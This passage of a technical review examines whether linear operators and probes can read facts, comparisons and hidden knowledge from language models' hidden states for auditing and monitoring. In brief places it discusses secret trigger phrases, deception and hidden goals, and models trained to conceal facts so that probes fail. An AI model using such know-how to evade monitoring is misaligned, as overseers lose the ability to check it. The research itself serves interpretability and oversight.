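and the second term is a product. Choosing Miles Davis's instrument rather than his birthplace is a choice of this kind, which is why the network of Ravfogel and colleagues needs a nonlinear step even though its embeddings are linear. A relation operator gets round the difficulty because the auditor fixes the relation in advance. Once *b* is a constant, the expression is linear in *x* and *y*.

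The same method works for any condition the auditor knows about, but the number of operators could grow quickly, because ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations and each might need its own. The method doesn't help with a condition nobody has thought of, such as a secret phrase that changes the model's behaviour.

### Writing the product down

An optimist can accept the whole proof and reply that it assumes the hidden state contains only *a* and *b*. Two neurons of an MLP are enough to compute the product:

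> *ab* = max(0, *a* + *b*) + max(0, −*a* − *b*) − 1

The network can then add the result along a third direction:

> *h* = *a***u** + *b***v** + *ab***w**

If **w** is at right angles to the other two, a linear map that measures the component along **w** recovers *ab* exactly. There is some reason to expect networks to store results this way, because a typical layer begins with a linear function of its input and can pick up whatever is linearly available. However, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes features that a model represents linearly from features that are also linearly accessible. If a model adds up too many overlapping directions, each feature still has a direction, but a linear map may not recover it cleanly.

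A model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello seems to store a product of this kind. Researchers tested whether its hidden states represented the board. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes for distinguishing black discs from white ones scored only 62 to 75 per cent, while probes for distinguishing the current player's discs from the opponent's reached 99 per cent.

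If *a* is the colour of a disc and *b* is the colour of the player to move, then *ab* represents whether the disc belongs to that player. The model encoded this product linearly, which made colour hard to recover with a linear probe, because *a* = (*ab*)*b* is itself a product. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that small nonlinear probes had already recovered the board with error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. Still, the failure of the linear probes had left room to doubt that the model represented the board at all. Linear probes worked once someone tested for the right feature, but the proof does not show which feature that will be.

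Products can also become readable by accident. The online discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* concerns linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B that could detect combinations of unrelated features, such as whether a statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". (XOR means that exactly one of two things is true, which corresponds to *ab* = −1.) One commenter suggests that the model writes each feature slightly differently depending on the other. If it writes *a* along **u**₁ when *b* is +1 and along **u**₂ when *b* is −1, the result is

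> *a*(**u**₁ + **u**₂)/2 + *ab*(**u**₁ − **u**₂)/2

The product then appears along **u**₁ − **u**₂, but only weakly if the two directions are close, and the model may not use it. The evidence is mixed. Another participant, using a different model and dataset, got at most 75 per cent accuracy on a similar combination, which a linear classifier can reach by getting three of the four cases right.

Even a faint product can matter for monitoring. If *b* is +1 in all of a probe's training examples, *a* and *ab* are identical, and the probe may learn a mixture of the two. When *b* is −1, they are opposites. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy network in which both were linearly readable, but reading the XOR took weights as large as 13, compared with 4 for the plain feature. This offers some reassurance, because probe training usually penalises large weights and so would tend to favour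 the plain feature.

### Where the views part

The dispute is therefore about what trained models encode, which algebra can't settle. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that models represent all features as linear directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. Findings such as circular representations of the days of the week contradict the strong hypothesis, while the weak one is very hard to refute. Auditors need a claim between the two, that the features they care about are linear in the model and at the layer they are inspecting. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is well defined only for a stated model, location, feature and dataset.

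The views differ on how many relations, and comparisons between subjects, are close to linear in practice, and on whether anyone can predict which. A working readout may show what the model knows, or only what someone can infer from its hidden states. An edit through a linear map may change what the model believes or only its next answer, and erasing linearly readable information may remove the knowledge or only hide it from linear probes. It is unclear whether linear maps can follow reasoning with several steps, which would require the model to represent each intermediate result in a readable form. The hardest case is deception and hidden goals, where the auditor may not know which condition to look for.

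## Which relations and comparisons are linear in practice

When Hernandez and colleagues tested GPT-J in 2023, their linear operators recovered the object for most subjects in 48 per cent of the 47 relations. The relation between a company and its CEO was among the worst. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method they tried matched its answers more than 6 per cent of the time. Changing the layer or the reference companies didn't help.

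The alternatives included adding a constant vector to the subject's hidden state and fitting a linear regression to eight examples. The Jacobian operator outperformed both in every category of relation.

Most of the relations that failed badly have people or companies as objects. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer, and that it instead uses a more complicated procedure over several layers. One such procedure is the associative storage described earlier, with a separate lookup for each company.

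The choice of layer also matters. For the sport a person plays, the operator worked on hidden states from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly. When the researchers removed the relation's words from the prompt, so that the sport came directly after the name, faithfulness kept improving in later layers. They suspect that late layers overwrite facts about the subject in order to predict the next word.

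### The same spread in a newer model

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo-3-7B, an open model from 2025, with the 28 relations whose subjects are named entities. This selection of their results shows how much relations still differ:

| Relation | Average number of subjects per object | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| person's professional sport | 63.6 | 95% |
| landmark's continent | 189.4 | 92% |
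| person's instrument | 85.5 | 89% |
| country's capital | 1.0 | 87.5% |
| landmark's country | 9.2 | 80% |
| person's university | 1.3 | 59% |
| company's headquarters | 4.1 | 54% |
| country's currency | 1.3 | 40% |
| person's father | 1.0 | 7.5% |
| company's CEO | 1.0 | 5% |

The high figures are probably inflated. The dataset has only 24 countries for the capital relation, and the score includes the eight from which Rohweder and colleagues built the operator and the eight that appear as examples in the prompt. They also chose the layer and the scaling factor *β* by how well the operator scored on some of the same subjects.

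The operator did worse on a harder test of 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. OLMo-3 named every capital correctly, but the operator got only 12 right. It succeeded for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset and for 5 of 13 additional ones, which appear less often in text. Some of its errors were famous cities with a connection to the country, such as Paris for Morocco and Geneva for Switzerland. An auditor who validated the operator only on well-known countries would overestimate how well it works on the rest.

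### Word forms

Relations between word forms, such as singular to plural, suit linear maps best. Xia and Kalita found that relation operators matched GPT-J in 95 per cent of cases across 14 such relations, against 61 per cent for other relations. When they dropped the constant *b* and used the matrix alone, the figures fell to 90 and 40 per cent. GPT-J therefore comes close, for word forms, to the pure matrix multiplication of Paccanaro and Hinton's original system.

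The constant *b* matters much more for some other relations. Xia and Kalita tested Llama-7b in several languages on the relation between things and their colours. The matrix alone scored 19 per cent, adding only *b* to the subject's hidden state scored 45 per cent, and the full operator scored 70 per cent.

Copying could explain part of the operators' success on word forms, because "strongest" may begin with the same token as "strong". Xia and Kalita checked for this and found that the operators generally ranked the correct form above the bare stem.

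*Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara, 2026) reports a similar ranking using another method, but its evidence is weaker than it looks. The method joins the vectors of two words into one and fits a matrix *M* to send related pairs to zero and unrelated pairs to a vector of length at least one. The error measures how far the related pairs end up from zero. The paper tests GloVe, an older set of word vectors, and two text encoders, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. The average error was zero for word forms, about 0.46 for encyclopedic relations, and between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the model, for relations of meaning such as opposites. For one relation of meaning, between a part and its whole, the error was above 1 with every model.

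The test itself produces much of this difference. India is related to both English and Hindi, and Britain to English. If *M* sends those three pairs to zero, then

> *M*(Britain, Hindi) = *M*(Britain, English) − *M*(India, English) + *M*(India, Hindi) = 0

Britain and Hindi are not a related pair, so the test requires the matrix to produce a vector of length at least one for them. No matrix can satisfy this test, whatever vectors the model uses. One-to-one relations don't have this problem. A joined GloVe vector has 600 numbers and no derivational relation had more than 202 pairs, so a matrix that fits every pair in a relation perfectly would normally exist even if the vectors were random. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues also measure the error on the same pairs they used to find *M*, so an error of zero doesn't show that the matrix works for new words.

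### A probe trained on the model's own answers

An operator can fail because the relation isn't linear or because eight Jacobians gave a poor estimate of the linear map. The trained probe of Valer and colleagues, which predicts the model's answers to a question from the hidden state for the text alone, helps to separate these explanations. Its training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities *q* are from the model's probabilities *p*:

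> KL = sum over answers of *p* × log(*p*/*q*)

The divergence is zero when the probe's probabilities match the model's exactly. Suppose the model gives "past" a probability of 80 per cent, and "present" and "future" 10 per cent each. A probe that gives 70, 15 and 15 per cent has a divergence of about 0.03, and one that gives 50, 25 and 25 per cent has a divergence of about 0.19. Divergence is a stricter test than faithfulness, under which both probes are correct because they rank "past" first.

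Valer and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four datasets of 8,000 to 10,000 sentences. The datasets covered which of 20 languages a sentence is in, its tense, whether it expresses an opinion, and whether it is true. For tense, the divergence at the final layer was about 0.02 on Llama and 0.23 on Gemma.

They also measured how well the probe's top answer matched the model's, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. At the middle layers, the probe scored about 0.9 or more for tense and truth on both models. For language it scored 0.98 on Llama but 0.62 on Gemma, and for opinion 0.88 on Llama but 0.50 on Gemma, whose answers hardly varied from one sentence to the next.

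The Jacobian operator performed nearly as well as the probe only on truth. So the probe found linear structure that the operator missed for tense and language on both models, and for opinion on Llama. The comparison was uneven, though, because the probe learned from at least 6,000 sentences per question and the operator from a small set. The operator also needed a different prompt format, and with that format the models sometimes gave nearly the same answer to everything.

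The comparison suggests that the operator results underestimate how much one can read from the model linearly, but a trained probe can't show whether they also underestimate how much the model computes linearly.

The probe can also predict the model's answers even if the model does the task poorly. When judging whether a sentence expresses an opinion, Llama was slightly less accurate than a rule that always gives the most common label, but the probe still predicted Llama's judgements well.

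Results also depended on wording. When Valer and colleagues asked Gemma which language a sentence was in, the probe's score was 12.5 points lower on average if the question was in Spanish or Italian rather than English or Chinese. Scores for Llama varied less, and rephrasing the question about truth made little difference to them. Strictly, such tests measure the linearity of a particular question, not of the relation itself.

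### Relations that share an operator

The operators for different relations have a lot in common. Christ and colleagues started from the 47 relations of the original dataset, whose matrices together have about 788 million entries on GPT-J. They replaced these with a structure in which every relation's matrix is a mixture of the same few small matrices:

> *W* = *P*(out) × (*c*₁*T*₁ + *c*₂*T*₂ + …) × *P*(in)

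*P*(in) reduces the subject's 4,096 numbers to, say, 50. The shared matrices *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on transform those 50 numbers, and *P*(out) expands the result back to 4,096. Only the weights *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on differ between relations, and the system computes them from a vector for each relation. With eight shared matrices, the whole structure needs about 462,000 numbers.

Versions of the structure with under a million numbers reproduced more of the correct objects than the 47 Jacobian operators, which averaged 41 per cent. But Christ and colleagues had trained their structure on correct objects, so the fairer test is on subjects left out of training. On an extended set of 79 relations, the structure got 42 per cent of these subjects right, compared with 30 per cent for always guessing the relation's most common object. It did better than guessing on 49 relations, the same on 8 and worse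 on 22. These scores measure agreement with the correct object, not with the model's own answer, so they aren't directly comparable with the faithfulness figures above.

To find out why the operators compress so well, Christ and colleagues applied each relation's operator to the subjects of every other relation, a test they call cross-evaluation. An operator that precisely captured its own relation should fail on all the others. Many did, but others worked across whole groups of relations. The operators for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personality trait all scored around 65 per cent on one another's subjects, and the occupation operator did better on traits than the trait operator did. The operators for the colour of a fruit's inside and outside were also interchangeable, though both scored only around 30 per cent. The same grouping appeared in Llama-3.1-8B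 and GPT-NeoX-20B.

Christ and colleagues conclude that an operator extracts a broad property, such as gender or "country of", rather than a specific relation. Some overlap between relations is more superficial. For example, the operator for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because "strong" and "strongest" start with the same letter.

The risk for an auditor is that an operator computes a slightly different relation from the intended one. For example, an operator meant to return a person's country of birth might instead return the country the model associates with the person's name. The two countries are the same for most people, so the errors would be concentrated among emigrants' children and others for whom they differ.

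Shared properties also limit what one can learn about a new relation. Except for arithmetic relations such as "plus 6", the compressed structure produced good operators for relations left out of training only when they closely resembled relations in the training set.

### Where the relation sits in the formula

To test whether the matrix *W* in the operator *βWs* + *b* represents the relation, Rohweder and colleagues combined the matrix from one relation with the constant *b* from another. They used two pairs of relations that share their subjects: a country's capital and largest city, and an athlete's sport and playing position. The table gives the number of correct objects on OLMo-3-7B.

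| Source of *b* | Subjects | Own *W* | *W* from the paired relation | *W* from "is known for" | *b* alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| playing position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The operator still produced 12 capitals when it combined the constant for capitals with the matrix for largest cities. The constant had largely determined which relation the operator computed. But the constant alone produced no capitals, so the information about the particular country must have come from *Ws*.

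In a simplified example of how this can happen, *b* for the capital relation adds 2 points to the score of every capital, and *Ws* for Australia adds 2 points to every Australian city. Canberra gets 4 points, while Sydney and Ottawa get 2 each. These scores stay the same if we replace *W* with the matrix for largest cities, provided that matrix also adds 2 points to Australian cities. But if we replace *b* with a constant that favours largest cities, Sydney gets the highest score. In this example, *b* represents the relation, and *W* converts the hidden state's information about Australia into scores for words.

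The picture is only partly right. Both pairs consist of similar relations. When Rohweder and colleagues used the matrix from a question about a country's currency, only 6 capitals and 5 largest cities were still correct, so *W* does contain something specific to the kind of answer. Mothers and fathers would have been a better test, because they are the same kind of answer for the same people, but those operators hardly ever gave the right name to begin with.

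If this finding holds more widely, one matrix might be enough to read several relations, but editing one relation might also change another. The edit formula uses only *W*, so if the matrices for capitals and largest cities are nearly interchangeable, an edit meant to change Australia's capital will tend to change its largest city too. Rohweder and colleagues did not test edits, so this is an inference.

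### Predicting which relations will work

If *W* mostly translates what the subject's hidden state already holds, it should be possible to predict an operator's success without looking at the relation. Rohweder and colleagues built a readout for this purpose, the entity lens. They take Jacobians *Jᵢ* for reference subjects *sᵢ* of the same type, such as other countries, with the prompt "… is known for", and compute

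> lens(*s*) = mean of *Jᵢ*(*s* − *sᵢ*)

The lens never uses the wording of the relation or any of its objects. Its output is converted into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. In that ranking, the answer the model gives when asked about the relation had a median position of about 7th for capitals, 5,100th for fathers and 32,000th for CEOs.

Across the 28 relations, this ranking predicted faithfulness with a Spearman correlation of 0.74, where 1 means identical orderings. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 whichever type of subject was left out. Rohweder and colleagues take this as evidence that an operator works when the subject readily evokes the answer.

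The lens needs to be used with care in practice. On six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 for GPT-J to 0.69 for Gemma 2 9B. On Qwen3 8B, it varied between 0.24 and 0.73 depending on the wording of the neutral prompt. A much simpler method, which scores the vocabulary directly with the subject's hidden state, reached 0.79 on the same model. The lens was also poor at predicting which individual facts within a relation the operator would get right, with a median correlation of 0.24. An auditor could therefore use it to flag a problem with CEOs in general, but it would be little help in checking any one company.

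Some individual failures occur because the model confuses the subject with something that has a similar name. For an actor called Rolf Thommessen, the top token was the beginning of "whistleblower", apparently because the model associated his surname with a law firm known for that work. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens returned words about computer-controlled machining (CNC).

Relations whose facts appear often in training text are more likely to have good operators. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) counted how often the subject and object of each fact occurred together in the training data of GPT-J and two OLMo models. The average count for a relation correlated at 0.82 with its causality score, which is the share of successful edits. The correlation was 0.66 for counts of subjects alone and 0.59 for counts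 of objects alone.

Average causality exceeded 90 per cent once subjects and objects had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, where Merullo and colleagues could examine versions saved during training, how early a relation reached the threshold made no difference. Some rarer relations also had good operators, so in these data the thresholds are sufficient but not necessary.

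A model can recall rare facts without having a good linear operator for them. OLMo-7B gave the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars, but edits succeeded for only 44 per cent. A star and its constellation had occurred together about 21 times on average.

Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link in OLMo-3-7B, with a correlation of 0.46 between joint frequency and faithfulness. The studies differ in their models, success measures and counting methods, so it is hard to say which figure is more typical. Frequency and the entity lens may also measure much the same thing, since a subject is likely to evoke whatever it often appears with.

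The entity lens predicts too little success for relations with few possible answers and too much for relations with many. Operators for the gender of a first name, which has only two possible answers, did 29 percentage points better than the lens predicted, while operators for a person's father did 38 points worse.

An uneven set of answers can also inflate an operator's score. The operator for a landmark's continent scored 92 per cent, but Merullo and colleagues left this relation out of their study because 74 per cent of its answers are Antarctica. Always answering "Antarctica" would therefore achieve most of that score.

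Scores based on first tokens sometimes measure very little. In the university relation, OLMo-3's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people, which doesn't identify the university. The birth and election years of US presidents appeared perfectly linear, scoring 100 per cent, until Rohweder and colleagues found that the first token was a blank space. After they corrected this, the scores fell to 74 and 79 per cent. Even the corrected scores can overstate precision, because OLMo-3 splits 1743 into "174" and "3", so the first token gives only the decade.

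Linear probes can also be used to identify which relation a text expresses, rather than which object belongs to a subject. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) found that probes did comparatively well at this when they read what each attention head adds to the hidden state. Their accuracy correlated with how specific the relation was, how connected its entities were, and how widely the signal was spread across heads.

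### Comparisons

A comparison involves two subjects, so a relation operator, which reads only one, doesn't directly apply. Suppose that a model represents a person's year of birth *n* along a single direction **u**, so that multiplying a hidden state *h* by **u** recovers the year. For two people,

> **u** · *h*₁ − **u** · *h*₂ = *n*₁ − *n*₂

If a linear function can read a person's birth year from their hidden state, the first person's birth year minus the second's is a weighted sum of the entries of the two hidden states. This difference is positive if the first person was born later, so it is a linear score for the question "Was the first person born after the second?" The model could answer by making the score of "yes" rise with the difference.

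No affine function can return the larger of any two numbers. Halfway between two inputs, an affine function returns the average of its values at those inputs. The larger number is 2 for both (0, 2) and (2, 0), so an affine function that is correct for both pairs must also return 2 at their midpoint, (1, 1), where the correct answer is 1.

An MLP needs only two neurons for the nonlinear part:

> larger of *a* and *b* = (*a* + *b*)/2 + [max(0, *a* − *b*) + max(0, *b* − *a*)]/2

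Returning the name of the later-born person, rather than the year, is also nonlinear because it is a conditional choice, which requires the kind of product discussed in the previous section.

One can still compute an operator for such a task, and its answers may look plausible. Take "the larger of 50 and *n*", with reference values of *n* spread evenly from 0 to 100. Below 50 the answer stays at 50 and the slope is 0. Above 50 the answer is *n* and the slope is 1. Averaging gives

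> operator(*n*) = *n*/2 + 25

This is exactly right only for *n* = 50. For *n* = 20 it returns 35 instead of 50, and for *n* = 80 it returns 65 instead of 80.

An auditor can avoid the problem by using a linear map to read both numbers from the hidden states, then comparing them outside the model. This shows which encoded number is larger, but not which item the model will choose.

In a *monotonic* representation, moving further along a direction always corresponds to a larger value, or always to a smaller one, but the values don't have to be evenly spaced. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) defines such representations for properties like Karl Popper's birth year, 1902, and presents a method for finding and changing them. Across several models and properties, it finds low-dimensional subspaces that correlate strongly with the numeric values.

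A monotonic representation preserves the order of items but may distort the distances between them. If a model represented city populations of 1, 10 and 100 million as 6, 7 and 8, an auditor could rank the cities correctly but would wrongly conclude that the gaps between them were equal. A readout that is too coarse can lose the order as well. For example, an operator that recovers only the decade of a president's birth can't order two presidents born in the same decade.

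*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) extends the idea from single numbers to comparisons, and argues that language models compare numeric properties in linear subspaces. This is compatible with the midpoint argument, because a model can represent both numbers in a linear subspace and still use a nonlinear step to select between them. An auditor could therefore use linear methods to monitor the inputs to a comparison, and might change its outcome by moving one of them, without a linear account of how the model chooses.

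### The models and relations that matter most for safety

The largest model in these tests of relations has 27 billion parameters, and most have between 1 and 9 billion. Christ and colleagues say they don't know whether their results extend to larger models, to models trained to follow instructions, or to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Valer and colleagues did use instruction-trained models, but only small ones. The frequency thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found hint that larger models need fewer examples to form a linear relation, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

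The relations are also mostly encyclopedic or grammatical. The closest to a safety question is whether a statement is true. An auditor of a frontier model would want to test others, such as which requests the model classifies as harmful or whose instructions take priority.

The predictors above give some reason for caution about these. Many of the subjects would be particular people or requests that appear rarely or never in training text, where operators for ordinary facts do worst. A high score would also be weaker evidence when there are only two possible answers, such as "harmful" and "harmless". A convincing measurement would have to include obscure subjects, exclude them from both building the operator and choosing the layer and *β*, and report how much better the operator does than always giving the most common answer.

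## Does a linear readout show what a model knows?

Even when an operator passes such a test, a single reading can still be ambiguous. If it returns "trumpet" for Miles Davis, the model may store the fact that he played the trumpet, or the operator may return "trumpet" for any musician the model has little information about. Linear readouts have recovered facts that models store but don't output. But models also produce plausible objects for subjects that don't exist, and a readout might do the same.

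### The attribute lens

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) defines a lens as an extra decoder that turns an intermediate hidden state into probabilities over the vocabulary. The simplest one, the logit lens, applies the model's own output step directly to the hidden state *h*. The attribute lens of Hernandez and colleagues applies a relation operator first:

> logit lens = output step(*h*)
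>
> attribute lens = output step(*βWh* + *b*)

The logit lens shows only the likely next word. Hernandez and colleagues ran GPT-J on the words "Bill Bradley was a" and applied two attribute lenses, one for sports and one for universities, to the same hidden states. Bradley, a US senator, had played basketball and studied at Princeton. Both lenses gave strong predictions at his name, although the text mentioned neither a sport nor a university.

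To test whether the lens can recover facts that the model doesn't state, they used false statements to make GPT-J contradict facts it knew. One kind of prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital city of England is Oslo, then began the same statement a third time for the model to complete. The other kind stated the falsehood once and added the instruction "Repeat exactly". They used 11,891 prompts of each kind, all about facts that GPT-J would otherwise have completed correctly. They then applied the lens to the last mention of the subject, which is "England" in this example.

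| Bait | Source of the ranking | True object first | In the top two | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeated falsehood | GPT-J's output | 2% | 33% | 41% |
| repeated falsehood | attribute lens | 54% | 65% | 71% |
| "Repeat exactly" | GPT-J's output | 3% | 17% | 25% |
| "Repeat exactly" | attribute lens | 63% | 73% | 78% |

The misleading text changed GPT-J's answer but apparently changed little of the information it held about England. In the first kind of prompt, the last "England" comes after both false statements, so the model could have adjusted its hidden state there to fit them. But the lens scores of 54 and 63 per cent are close to the operators' average faithfulness of 59 per cent on ordinary prompts, though the averages may weight the relations differently. GPT-J probably copied "Oslo" from the earlier text when it had to answer.

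The output also contained more information than the first column suggests. After a repeated falsehood, the true object was GPT-J's second most likely token in 31 per cent of cases. An auditor who looked at the top two tokens would have seen it in those cases without a lens.

The result shows that a fact can be read from a model's hidden states even when the model states something else. But Hernandez and colleagues chose facts that GPT-J gets right when nothing distracts it, so asking again without the distracting text would have worked better than the lens. That text also changed only the prompt. Training a model to conceal a fact could change the hidden states themselves, and an operator built from the model's honest answers might then not work on them.

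### An answer for every subject

The lens gives a most likely object for every hidden state, even an invented name's. The published results of the bait test don't include a baseline that always names the most common object, so it is hard to tell how many correct readings came from the subject's hidden state and how many were the lens's default answer.

Models often answer questions about invented names too, and the kind of relation seems to matter. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about 200 invented subjects for each of 15 relations. For example, they asked which constellation the star Bolo-03459 is in and got the answer "Scorpius". The right response is to admit ignorance, so they counted any specific answer as a hallucination. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found names that matched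 or closely resembled real ones in only 5 of the 3,000 prompts.

They measured how linear each relation is on real facts. For each relation they fitted an affine map from subjects' hidden states to objects' hidden states on 75 per cent of the facts, and tested it on the rest:

> linearity = average of [cos(*Ws* + *b*, *o*) − cos(*s*, *o*)]

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The score therefore measures how much closer the map's output is to the object than the unchanged subject is. The score was 0.62 for company CEOs and 0.94 for the countries of landmarks.

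In all four models, hallucination was more common for more linear relations. The table gives the correlation and the average share of invented subjects that received a specific answer under three instructions.

| Model | Correlation with linearity | "Answer with a single short phrase" | No instruction | Told to admit ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.66 | 64% | 38% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 21% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
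| Mistral-7B | 0.84 | 48% | 27% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 87% | 27% | 0% |

The correlations are for the short-phrase instruction. Without any instruction, they were between 0.66 and 0.80 for three of the models, while Llama hallucinated too rarely for its correlation to be meaningful. Two larger Mistral models, with 24 and 123 billion parameters, had correlations of 0.90 and 0.58.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation gives the model a general way to get from any subject to some object, even for a subject it has never seen. For a nonlinear relation, the model would need the particular fact, and a missing fact would be easier to notice. Wrong answers about real subjects fit this account. For the more linear relations, wrong answers were more often the right kind of thing, such as "Nike" as the maker of a camera part. For the less linear ones, the models more often invented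 an entity, such as "Salomon Menuhin" as the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin. Linear relations also had more correct answers, so linearity is associated with both knowledge and plausible invention.

This evidence is all correlational and covers only 15 relations. The main rival explanation is that when a relation has few possible objects, or a few very common ones, it is easier both to fit a linear map and to guess the answer. Lu and colleagues controlled for this in six ways, and linearity remained a statistically significant predictor of hallucination in five. It fell short (*p* = 0.09) when they controlled for the effective number of objects, a count that gives less weight to rare ones.

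The linearity score may add to the problem. A map that ignored the subject and always returned the average constellation vector would score well if the vectors for constellations lie close together. Constellations scored 0.92, yet on GPT-J the Jacobian operator gave the same constellation as the model only 41 per cent of the time. The two figures come from different models and methods, but the gap suggests that a map can score well by returning a vector near those for constellations in general, without identifying the right one.

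Lu and colleagues can reply with a check against faithfulness, which correlated with their linearity score at 0.86 to 0.90 and with hallucination at 0.53 to 0.83. Faithfulness averaged 53 to 56 per cent, whereas always giving the most common token would have scored 20 per cent. The maps therefore use information about the particular subject, at least when the subject is real.

For an auditor, the worrying possibility is that a relation operator may return a plausible object whether or not the model holds the fact. This is an inference, but the operator's formula also points towards it. Because the operator is an affine map, one can write it as

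> operator(*s*) = operator(average reference state) + *βW*(*s* − average reference state)

For an invented musician whose hidden state is near the average, the second term is small. The operator then returns the instrument that scores highest in the first term, which is the same for every subject. That might be "guitar" if several of the eight reference musicians play it. If the name sounds Spanish, the second term may add whatever the model associates with Spanish names. If "trumpet" were the default, a reading of "trumpet" would be little evidence of what the model knows about Miles Davis.

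Even a modest rate of such defaults would matter when the model lacks the fact for most subjects. Suppose an auditor uses the operator to read which instrument each of 1,000 people plays, and the model holds this fact for 100 of them. The operator returns the right instrument with high confidence for 80 of those 100, and some instrument with high confidence for 270 (30 per cent) of the other 900. Only 80 of the 350 confident readings, or about 23 per cent, would then reflect a fact the model holds.

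A model can decline to answer, and the last column of the table shows that a simple instruction makes it do so almost every time for invented subjects. This test doesn't establish whether the instruction also makes the model decline questions it could have answered. A relation operator can't decline, because its builders use only prompts that the model answered. Scoring can be more careful for readers that describe hidden states in English. For example, the scoring prompt in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a category for descriptions with no signal about the attribute.

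### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

Relying on answers alone has the opposite weakness, because a model may hold facts that never appear in its answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs every correct answer to a question with every plausible incorrect one, and defines the model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score.

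The score can be *external*, computed from the model's output, or *internal*, computed from its hidden states. The three external scores are the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability of the word "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has processed the question and the candidate answer. If the internal score ranks answers better than every external score, the model has *hidden knowledge*.

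One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Of the six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" were acceptable and four were wrong, including three versions of "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each acceptable answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs. Scoring answers by the model's probability of generating them ranked the acceptable answer higher in 3 pairs, asking the model to verify each answer did so in 5, and the probe did so in all 8.

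Gekhman and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling about 1,000 answers to each question. On average, the probe's knowledge score was 40 per cent higher than the best external method's. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

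This is good evidence that models encode facts they don't state, but weaker evidence for relation operators. The probe reads the hidden state after the model has seen the candidate answer, so the model's nonlinear layers may already have compared the answer with the question. The subject's hidden state alone may not contain the object. The probe also had an advantage over the external scores because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on about 2,000 other questions with known answers.

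An auditor would also have to supply the right answer. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose only to 24 per cent, from 21 per cent for the model's ordinary answer. It reached 32 per cent when they added the right answer to every list that lacked it. The auditor also could not take the probe's probabilities literally. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" 47 per cent and "Volvo" 8 per cent, so a cut-off at 50 per cent would have rejected both.

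Better questions can close some of the gap without access to hidden states. Asking a model to verify an answer beat the other external scores in every test by Gekhman and colleagues, and it largely explains why Llama's gap was small. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares 13 models and reports that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encode 95 to 98 per cent of the facts tested. They failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent when they answered directly, but 11 to 12 per cent when they could reason first.

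*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes another test that takes little compute. It gives the model the first token of the right answer and lets the model produce the rest. A model might complete the first letters of "Alton" correctly without knowing anything about Miles Davis's birthplace, so as a control, the test compares the correct start with incorrect starts of the same type and similar prior probability.

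### What the readout costs

Valer and colleagues needed about 30 minutes per relation to build a Jacobian operator for one layer, on models of 2 and 8 billion parameters. At that rate, operators for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 16 hours per relation. Their trained probe took about 40 minutes per relation for all layers together. A computer that answered ten short questions a second would answer 18,000 in the half hour needed to build one operator for one layer.

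Both methods still require asking the model questions. The probe of Valer and colleagues is trained on the model's answers to thousands of them, and measuring an operator's faithfulness requires answers to compare it with. The method of Gekhman and colleagues is also demanding, because it needs many sampled answers per question and a second model to label them. They say this kept them from testing larger models.

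Once an operator exists, though, using it takes little compute. On GPT-J, multiplying by a full matrix *W* takes about 17 million multiplications, and the output step takes about 205 million more. Reading 47 relations from a name the model has already processed would take about 10 billion multiplications, less than the model needs for two more tokens. Asking 47 separate questions would take far more. This makes a readout better suited than questions to monitoring a model in use, where an auditor wants to check many relations at once without interrupting the conversation.

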